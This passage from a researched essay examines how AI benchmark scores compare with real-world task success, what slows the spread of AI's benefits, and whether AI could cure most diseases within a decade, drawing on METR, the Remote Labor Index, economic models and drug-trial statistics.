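An automatic grader needs a task with a definite right answer, and many tasks at work don't have one. Lee points out that real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of how its time-horizon tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other AI agents, and few have penalties for mistakes.

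Ease of checking also affects training, because rewarding models for passing checks works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can confirm the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A benchmark of checkable tasks therefore tests models on the kind of work they have practised most. If 40% of a job were checkable and an agent succeeded at 90% of that part but only 30% of the rest, its benchmark score would be about 90%, but its success rate across the whole job would be 54%.

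In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR tried to measure the other part. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use.

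Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The tasks are a small sample, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. The results are good evidence that the 27-hour time horizon doesn't extend to every kind of research work, but they don't establish the time horizon for work that depends on judgement.

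### Paid freelance projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index to test whether agents can do paid remote work from start to finish. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, which the researchers collected from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

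The best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* updated the results in July 2026, and Anthropic's November announcement added newer models.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
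| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of this rise, because the Center for AI Safety also ran the three July models with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. But better scaffolding alone could not plausibly take an agent from six projects to 99.

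The index is much closer to paid work than SWE-bench Verified is, but it differs from a job in two ways that matter to a buyer. Freelance projects come with a brief, so someone has already decided what needs doing. The evaluators can also compare each delivery with a professional's finished version, while a real client would have to judge without one whether a delivery was among the 41% or the 59%.

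### What OpenAI's and Google's own records show

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

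Those benchmark estimates come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's general capability score, compiled by Epoch AI, into a time horizon. METR did not measure these time horizons directly, so some of the gap may be conversion error.

OpenAI's figures mostly support Naam at 80% success. Its November report, which gave the 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour research tasks, also covers tasks of four to eight hours. The horizons in the table come from drawing METR's S-shaped curve through each month's two results, placing each result at the geometric midpoint of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

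| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes the adjustment and this one doesn't. The 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, as he argues, but the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of about one doubling every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. Both 80% figures are far below the ranges OpenAI reported, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and the 50% figures are more reliable.

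At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's two and a quarter. Much of the gap could come from how each organisation times people. METR's times come from people new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a tenfold difference would explain nearly all of the gap at 50% success, but Naam's benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long at 80%.

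The internal records also have problems. OpenAI reported in September that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, using an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and that it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also began delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Google DeepMind published its chart for only one period, so the chart can't show how fast anything is growing.

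In the records, success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate for code that runs finished models for users was 25%, although benchmark scores have been highest in programming. TechRadar also reports that work that looked complete sometimes contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

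OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a time horizon as the length of job they can hand over to a model. His stronger claim, that the charts show the wrong rate of progress, depends on choosing the 80% line.

### When scores are too low

Benchmarks can also understate what AI does in practice. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by a member of METR's staff, gives examples from February 2026 of agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), or converted a very large game to run on another system. Each project would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' time horizons suggested. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6,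 which came out that month, was about 12 hours.

All of these projects had a very clear goal, and an agent that writes a compiler can test it on thousands of programs. A request to improve a company's internal tools might take an experienced employee an hour but leave an agent with nothing to check its work against. When tasks differ this much in how easily an agent can find its own mistakes, their length is a poor guide to whether it can finish them.

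Measurements are also less precise near the top of a test's range. Lee reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Most benchmarks also score an agent working alone, and many people don't use agents that way. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An agent that stops halfway, gets a hint and finishes may save its user most of a day, but it would fail a test that allowed no hints. On the Remote Labor Index, a design that needs ten minutes of repair gets the same score as a blank page.

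OpenAI's researchers seem to value this kind of help. A survey asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are opinions from people who build the product, and they are weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent with a 46% success rate is not useful for serious work.

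Sceptics' figures have also gone out of date. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* cited the original Remote Labor Index results, including a 1.7% success rate for GPT-5, as evidence that AI struggles to automate remote work. Those results were accurate for the agents of late 2025, but thirteen months after the index appeared, the best agent's success rate had risen from 2.5% to 41.3%.

### What a single score supports

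Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that an extra benchmark point, unlike an extra degree Celsius, isn't the same increase everywhere on the scale, and that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another at the kind of task in the test, but it doesn't show how much better. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, 2.6 times Fable 5's 15.8%. It may have gained most of those extra projects by slightly improving work that had only just fallen short, or it may have learned to do things that Fable 5 could not do at all.

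The 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI could take over 41% of freelance work. The index gives small and large commissions the same weight, its 240 projects don't cover everything freelancers do, and the result is for one model with particular scaffolding and settings. Even the ranking may not hold for other kinds of work, since OpenAI's agents ranged from 25% to 79% within a single company.

A firm would learn more about whether an agent can do its work by giving the agent fifty past assignments than by looking at test scores. People who know the work would grade the results without being told which ones came from the agent. If the agent succeeded on about half the assignments, the firm could estimate its true success rate to within about 14 percentage points either way. That estimate is imprecise, but it is based on the firm's own tasks.

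## What has to happen before an AI capability becomes a public benefit?

Suppose a firm tests an agent on fifty of its past assignments and the agent does well. Nobody outside the firm has benefited yet. A developer still has to build the agent into a tool that staff can use, staff have to start using it, managers have to reorganize the work around it, and customers have to get something better, cheaper or sooner. Smarter AI shortens some of these steps but has little effect on others.

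### From a method to a measured gain

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. It separates inventing a method from building products and from the spread of those products through society. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits the spread into two stages and gives each of the four stages its own example and kind of evidence.

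| Stage | Example | Evidence that it has happened | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation: a usable product | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
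| Adaptation of work and institutions | Extremely personalised software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

AI companies mostly publish evidence for the top row. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They credited Google with publishing the cost, and accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long stretches without getting stuck. But even if Google's account is entirely accurate, it doesn't show whether a business could run on such an operating system.

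AI products can fail in use after doing well in tests. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Its test results were therefore partly based on identifying cases that doctors had already diagnosed, which doesn't help a hospital that wants an early warning.

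Even when a product works, people may use it very little. A study from August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has surely grown since then, but any newer survey that doesn't ask about hours will also overstate how much people use generative AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, still thought that people were adopting the tools "in the most normal way imaginable".

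Adaptation can take longest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the historian Paul David, who found that electric power hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified their plants gained little until they redesigned the whole layout around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. Institutions can also fail to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

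The stages also depend on each other, because developers often need users to improve a product. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and that driving produced data for better software. This took over two decades because a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little each round.

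Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their central claim, that benefits come from deploying AI and not from developing it, is almost a tautology. A critic can still dispute the pace, which they put at decades. Their evidence is mainly the history of earlier technologies, and AI has moved faster than that in software. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but by January 2026 Amodei reported that some very strong engineers were handing over almost all their coding. Software is the easy case, though, since a programmer can start using a tool without rebuilding a factory. AI companies have also begun to work on deployment themselves. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to help the tractor maker John Deere and its farmers use AI for advice on pesticides. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still made the same argument about jobs, that companies have to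 build products, change how people work and deal with regulation.

### What holds back an AI that is already very capable

Amodei assumes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and asks what would still slow it down. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes treating intelligence as an input too, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale.

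"Machines of Loving Grace" lists five factors that limit what greater intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world and a lack of data. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

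Some systems are also intrinsically hard to predict, such as three objects that pull on each other by gravity (the three-body problem). Small errors in the starting measurements grow fast. If the error doubled every year, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only ten years. People impose limits too, through laws, habits and governments. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts as working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Physical laws set the strictest limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

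Amodei expects these five limits to constrain intelligence at first and intelligence to increasingly find ways around them, although they will never disappear completely and physical laws can't be changed. With AI's help, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or persuade governments to make drug trials less bureaucratic.

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, thought Amodei had overrated the limits. One asked how anyone could be confident that no workaround exists when AI would put far more intellectual labour into a problem than civilisation ever has. Another expected humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he writes that AI will probably improve itself, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They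 argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better AI can't remove them, and that some should stay, because societies shouldn't let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

The commenters are right that nobody can prove a limit has no workaround, but workarounds usually take time too, which matters when a benefit is promised by a certain date. For example, a physicist who gets around a shortage of data by building a bigger accelerator still has to wait for it to be built.

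### The arithmetic of a partly accelerated process

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. Let f be the share of a process's time that AI accelerates, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. Here, (1 − f) is the time spent on work that AI does not speed up, and f/s is the time the rest takes once AI has sped it up.

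In a lawsuit that lasts 20 months, the client's lawyers might spend 8 months on research and drafting and the other 12 waiting for hearing dates, the other side's replies and the judge's ruling. The share of the time that AI can shorten, f, is then 0.4. If AI makes the lawyers' part ten times faster, the case takes 12.8 months, a speed-up of 1.56. If AI makes that part a hundred times faster, the case takes about 12.1 months, so the second tenfold improvement saves the client only about three more weeks. Even if AI did the lawyers' part instantly and perfectly, the case would still take 12 months.

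The lawyers also have to check what the AI wrote. If that takes a month, the case lasts 13.8 months, and the speed-up drops to 1.45. An unreliable AI needs more checking, so its errors delay the case even when the lawyers catch all of them.

The formula holds waiting time constant, but in law it might change. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that advanced AI will not by default get clients the results they want at lower cost. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarises the paper's three bottlenecks as regulatory barriers, adversarial dynamics and errors of human oversight. The regulatory barriers include rules against practising law without a licence, which may keep consumers from using AI for legal help. Adversarial dynamics could lengthen the wait in the example. If AI makes it easy for both sides to file more documents, the judge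 has more to read. If that added 7.2 months, the case would again take 20 months and the client would have gained nothing.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that people keep the same process. Suppose both sides agree to let an online arbitrator decide within 3 months. With the faster drafting, the dispute then takes 3.8 months, about a fifth of the original time. This is the kind of workaround Amodei has in mind. Nearly all of the extra gain comes from replacing the slow step, and it depends on the parties accepting the arbitrator and the decision being legally enforceable. The formula also leaves out people who could never afford a lawyer. A competent AI might make it possible for them to have a case at all, so there is no earlier duration to compare with.

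Amodei's central estimate for biology is a tenfold speed-up, with 50 to 100 years of progress made in 5 to 10. If biology were a single project, this would require that the parts AI didn't accelerate took up no more than 10% of the original time, even if AI did everything else instantly. An AI that worked at 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, would have to accelerate about 91% of the process. At 10 times, the bottom of his range, it would have to accelerate all of it. But biology consists of many projects, and scientists can run ten experiments side by side without shortening any of them. AI could therefore raise the number of discoveries per year far more than it shortens the wait for a particular one. Amodei's argument relies partly on running projects in parallel, since he thinks most of the big discoveries in biology are independent of one another.

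### Weak links in an economy

Economists have a version of the same argument for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. A restaurant with unlimited free food still needs a kitchen and someone to serve. They call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one sets a ceiling on the total. If Yᵢ is the output of task i, total output is:

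Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so total output stays finite even if output of some tasks is infinite.

If σ is one-half, the exponents become −1, and making some tasks s times more productive multiplies output by exactly 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), where f is now the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks. If an activity that accounts for 2% of spending became infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2%. The result is sensitive to σ. Infinite productivity in 40% of the economy would multiply output by 1.7 if σ is 0.5 and by 7.7 if σ is 0.8. Workers whom machines replace can also move to the remaining tasks, which raises the limit on output but does not remove it.

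The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving at the historical rate, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, which implies that an AI model that can do work no earlier model could do may matter more than one that is even better at something AI already does well. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms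 had automated in which years. They call this their "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers may change.

In their model, incomes explode if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, but only after the last weak links are automated, in about 2060.

### The case for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because companies are adding computing power (2.5-fold) and models are becoming more efficient to run (10-fold). This growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI matches the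 total effort of human researchers, which they consider fairly likely within a decade or two, total research effort will grow mainly as fast as AI's contribution does.

They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With both included, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to nearly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

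They consider the objection that research needs laboratories and slow experiments as well as thought. They reply that with so much thinking available, researchers could design extremely informative experiments, get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations and eventually have robots run the rest. To be careful, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. The increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

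This allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume the figure rather than estimate it, and a fixed multiplier implies that enough extra thinking can always make up for slow experiments. But in the lawsuit, once drafting took almost no time, speeding it up further barely helped. If experiments are a weak link in the same way, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking might achieve little more than a ten-thousand-fold one, and the gains would depend on how quickly people can build robots, equipment and good simulations.

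MacAskill and Moorhouse's other reply is stronger. They argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one, so the world could have a century of progress in a decade "even if there were no progress at all in medicine". If half of all fields speed up 20-fold and the other half don't speed up, the average speed-up is 10.5-fold, which is enough for that. But a product that needs both halves equally improves only 1.9 times as fast, under the weak-links formula with σ at one-half. A better encryption method may need only mathematics and software, where progress could be very fast, but a new cancer drug also needs the slow fields. So they could be right about the century while a particular promise about medicine fails.

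### Why benefits need not arrive together

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics least. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to reach different sectors at different times. Three properties account for much of the difference:

- **How checkable the result is.** Checks help developers train AI, as they have in coding, and help users catch its mistakes.
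- **How costly an error is.** Where mistakes are expensive, people need more evidence before they let AI act alone, and developers can't learn by trial and error.
- **How much of the work is physical or regulated.** This part of the work doesn't speed up just because the thinking does.

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical work in each sector.

| Sector | How checkable? | Cost of an error | Physical or regulated? |
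|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | High: software can verify a formal proof | Low | Very little |
| Software | High for whether it runs, lower for whether it is easy to maintain | Low for a draft, high in a live bank system | Little |
| Weather forecasting | High: the weather arrives within days | Medium to high | Little, apart from collecting data |
| School teaching | Low: learning takes months to show and has many causes | Medium | Much |
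| Legal services | Low: lawyers disagree about strategy | High | Much, mostly regulation |
| Self-driving cars | Medium: trips are easy to record, but serious crashes are rare | Very high | Almost all |
| Clean energy | Medium: output is easy to meter, effects on the climate are not | High | Almost all |
| Drug development | Low until patients have taken the drug, often for years | Very high | Almost all |

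Benefits should come earliest at the top of the table, but individual rows may not follow that order, because some sectors get more investment or have had a long head start. Companies had worked on self-driving cars for many years before language models became useful to lawyers.

Tasks within a sector also differ. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, while preparing a court filing takes judgement, and that automating court filings would change the legal profession far more.

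A high rating for AI's ability at a task doesn't determine what happens to the people who do that work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, and he urged hospitals to stop training radiologists. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that radiology will grow for decades, and he adds that nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains.

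Harmful uses of AI can skip most of these steps. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and Jones warns that someone could use a system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system. A criminal can exploit a software flaw the same day an AI finds it, while a hospital may need months to test and install the repair.

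## Could AI cure most diseases within a decade?

Drug development came last in the ranking of sectors, yet AI executives have made their boldest promises about it. Amodei predicted 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years in his essay, and in his roadshow video he predicted cures for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in less than a decade. According to Financial Express, Hassabis has spoken of cures for all diseases within a decade.

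A decade is probably too short for AI to cure most diseases. AI has become good at proposing molecules, but a new drug still typically needs seven or eight years of human trials and official review, and most drugs fail along the way.

### How a conditional claim acquired a date

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's essay begin when powerful AI first exists. They would end between 2032 and 2037 if it arrived in 2027, or between 2040 and 2045 if it arrived in 2035. Amodei also wrote that his list of medical advances was "not based on any rigorous methodology" and would almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

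Three months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that 100 years of progress could take five or ten "if we really get this A.I. stuff right", and that a doubling of the human lifespan was not at all crazy. Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025) reported that this could happen as soon as 2030, which counts the five years from the speech instead of from the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei guessed on the same occasion that AI would surpass people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and five years from then is 2031 or 2032. Nobody could observe a doubled lifespan by any of these dates, since someone who is 75 in 2030 will not turn 150 until 2105.

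CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quotes an August 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", though he admitted that this sounds crazy even to biologists. A month earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he had told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He may believe that such rapid progress is about to begin, but he left out of the August post that his prediction depends on it.

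In another August post, Amodei called it the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, that they had not yet delivered on their big promises (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). The claims in Anthropic's share prospectus are more cautious than those of its chief executive. It says AI could speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and other diseases, but gives no date.

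"Relics of the past" is also a stronger claim than "possible to cure". Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the mid-20th century, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that wiping out infectious diseases worldwide depends on poverty and inequality as well as on medicine.

Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and Amodei reasons that people were already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% cut he considers possible would take about 148 years. Reaching 95% in ten years would require a fall of about 26% every year. Amodei expects new kinds of treatment to beat the old trend, and they might, but AI would have to do more than achieve a century of ordinary progress in a decade.

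### From a molecule to a medicine

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease, and a search for a molecule that acts on it. Researchers test the molecule on cells and animals and, if it looks safe enough, on people in three phases. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage lasts. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports how many of nearly 11,000 drug programmes got through each phase between 2014 and 2023. The table takes the durations and the success rate for laboratory and animal tests from the first paper, and the other success rates from the second.

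| Stage | What happens | Months until the next stage | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Researchers look for toxic effects and signs that the drug works | 31 | 68% |
| Phase 1 | Doctors test safety and dose, in about 50 people per trial | 17 | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Doctors look for a first sign of benefit, in about 235 people per trial | 27 | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Doctors measure the benefit against a placebo or existing treatment, in about 630 people per trial | 26 | 55% |
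| Review | The regulator checks the evidence and decides | 16 | 92% |

These stages take nearly ten years in total, including just over seven for human trials and review. For cancer drugs, trials and review take more than eight years. Finding the target and the molecule comes first, so about 12 years is a reasonable round figure for the whole process.

Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 47 reach Phase 2, 13 reach Phase 3, and fewer than seven reach patients. The share that reaches patients is lower for most of the diseases in Amodei's video. Chancellor gives 4.7% for cancer, 5.3% for neurology (which includes Alzheimer's), 6.0% for heart and circulatory disease, and 8.8% for psychiatry.

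The overall success rate of drugs in clinical trials has fallen over the past decade, from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis to 6.7%. Part of the fall may be because companies now enrol more patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit, so they drop weak drugs before the expensive later trials. A company that used AI to reject weak candidates sooner might report more failures in Phase 1 and still make more medicines.

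Suppose finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes 4 of the 12 years, and AI eliminates those 4 years. Patients would still wait 8 years, and by the speed-up formula the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. Amodei's "less than a decade" ends in November 2036. On the usual schedule, a drug would have to enter human trials by about the end of 2028 to reach patients by then. At current success rates, companies would need about 15 candidates in Phase 1 for each approval, or 21 for each cancer drug. AI could help them find that many, which would lead to more medicines but wouldn't make the first ones available sooner.

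### Would AI speed up the trials too?

Amodei anticipated this objection and argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it helps. A drug that works extremely well would not need one. He points to the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators authorised within nine months, and thinks a timeline of about a year per drug is realistic.

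He is right that trials can be smaller when a drug works better. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (σ/Δ)² people in each of two groups, where Δ is the average improvement and σ measures how much patients' scores vary. If the drug improves the average score by a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 people. If it improves the score by a whole σ, each group needs 16, and a hospital could enrol all 32 patients in weeks.

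After enrolling patients, doctors still have to follow them until the result shows. Transformer reports that Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that a better drug doesn't make it faster to prove that it is better. A trial testing whether a drug keeps patients in remission for five years has to follow them for five years.

How much this matters depends on the disease. If most untreated patients die within six months, a trial of a drug that keeps them alive will show the benefit in about a year. Covid vaccine trials were similarly quick because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. Preventing a slow disease takes much longer to test. Damage from Alzheimer's builds up for years before symptoms appear, so a drug that a healthy 55-year-old takes to avoid dementia at 75 may show no benefit for many years. Amodei's hopes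 for Alzheimer's rest mainly on prevention, and he is especially excited about drugs that attack cancer "in its infancy", so the trials he needs most are the slow ones.

Biomarkers are measurements, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that predict how a patient will do later, so they could shorten the wait for trial results. Amodei and Teslo both want better ones. But researchers can only trust a biomarker after seeing that it predicts patient outcomes, and the data for that comes from trials that run at today's speed. Stored blood samples from old trials would help for some diseases.

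If AI made discovery instant and also halved the time for trials and review, a drug would take 4 years instead of 12, a threefold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole process would have to take about 14 months. Amodei's estimate of a year per drug meets that, but only if nearly every new drug does as well as the Covid vaccines did.

AI might do more good by raising success rates. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 from 28% to 56%, twice as many drugs would be approved from the same number of candidates, even if trials took just as long. History is discouraging, though. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold over six decades, despite enormous improvements in scientific tools.

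Amodei replies that earlier tools each sped up one part of the work, while powerful AI would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods. He thinks a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and CAR-T therapy (immune cells that doctors re-engineer to attack cancer), drive most progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. CRISPR is his best example because biologists knew about the bacterial system behind it for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool, and a cleverer reader of the literature might well have seen its potential sooner.

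A treatment that works in one group of diseases can take many years to extend to another. CAR-T has largely cured some leukaemias, but Prasad, who once heard predictions that it would have stopped most solid tumours by now, notes that US regulators have not approved it for any.

### Why proteins were easier than cancer

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual evidence that AI can transform biology. Researchers working by hand had needed about 50 years to find the shapes of half the proteins in the human body. In July 2021 DeepMind published predictions for the full set, and it has since published more than 200 million predicted structures.

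Transformer explains why the problem suited AI so well. Biologists had already collected a large, clean database of known shapes, the answer took the same form each time, and laboratories had ways to check it. Cancer has none of these advantages. It is more than 200 diseases, the cure might be a pill or a living cell, and much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills the cell, so researchers can't watch the same cell change over time. Robots also still struggle with laboratory tasks such as handling newborn mice.

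General-purpose AI has also begun to do protein work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes asking Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many modern medicines do. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets. The binding was strong for at least six targets, and a drug that binds strongly works at a lower dose.

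OpenAI announced similar results for its GPT-6 models in November 2026. The designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to all five targets, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

Anthropic's 14 out of 15 refers to targets and OpenAI's 11% refers to designs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Failed designs matter little at this stage because the laboratory can discard them. Researchers still have to turn a binder into something safe that works in a living body.

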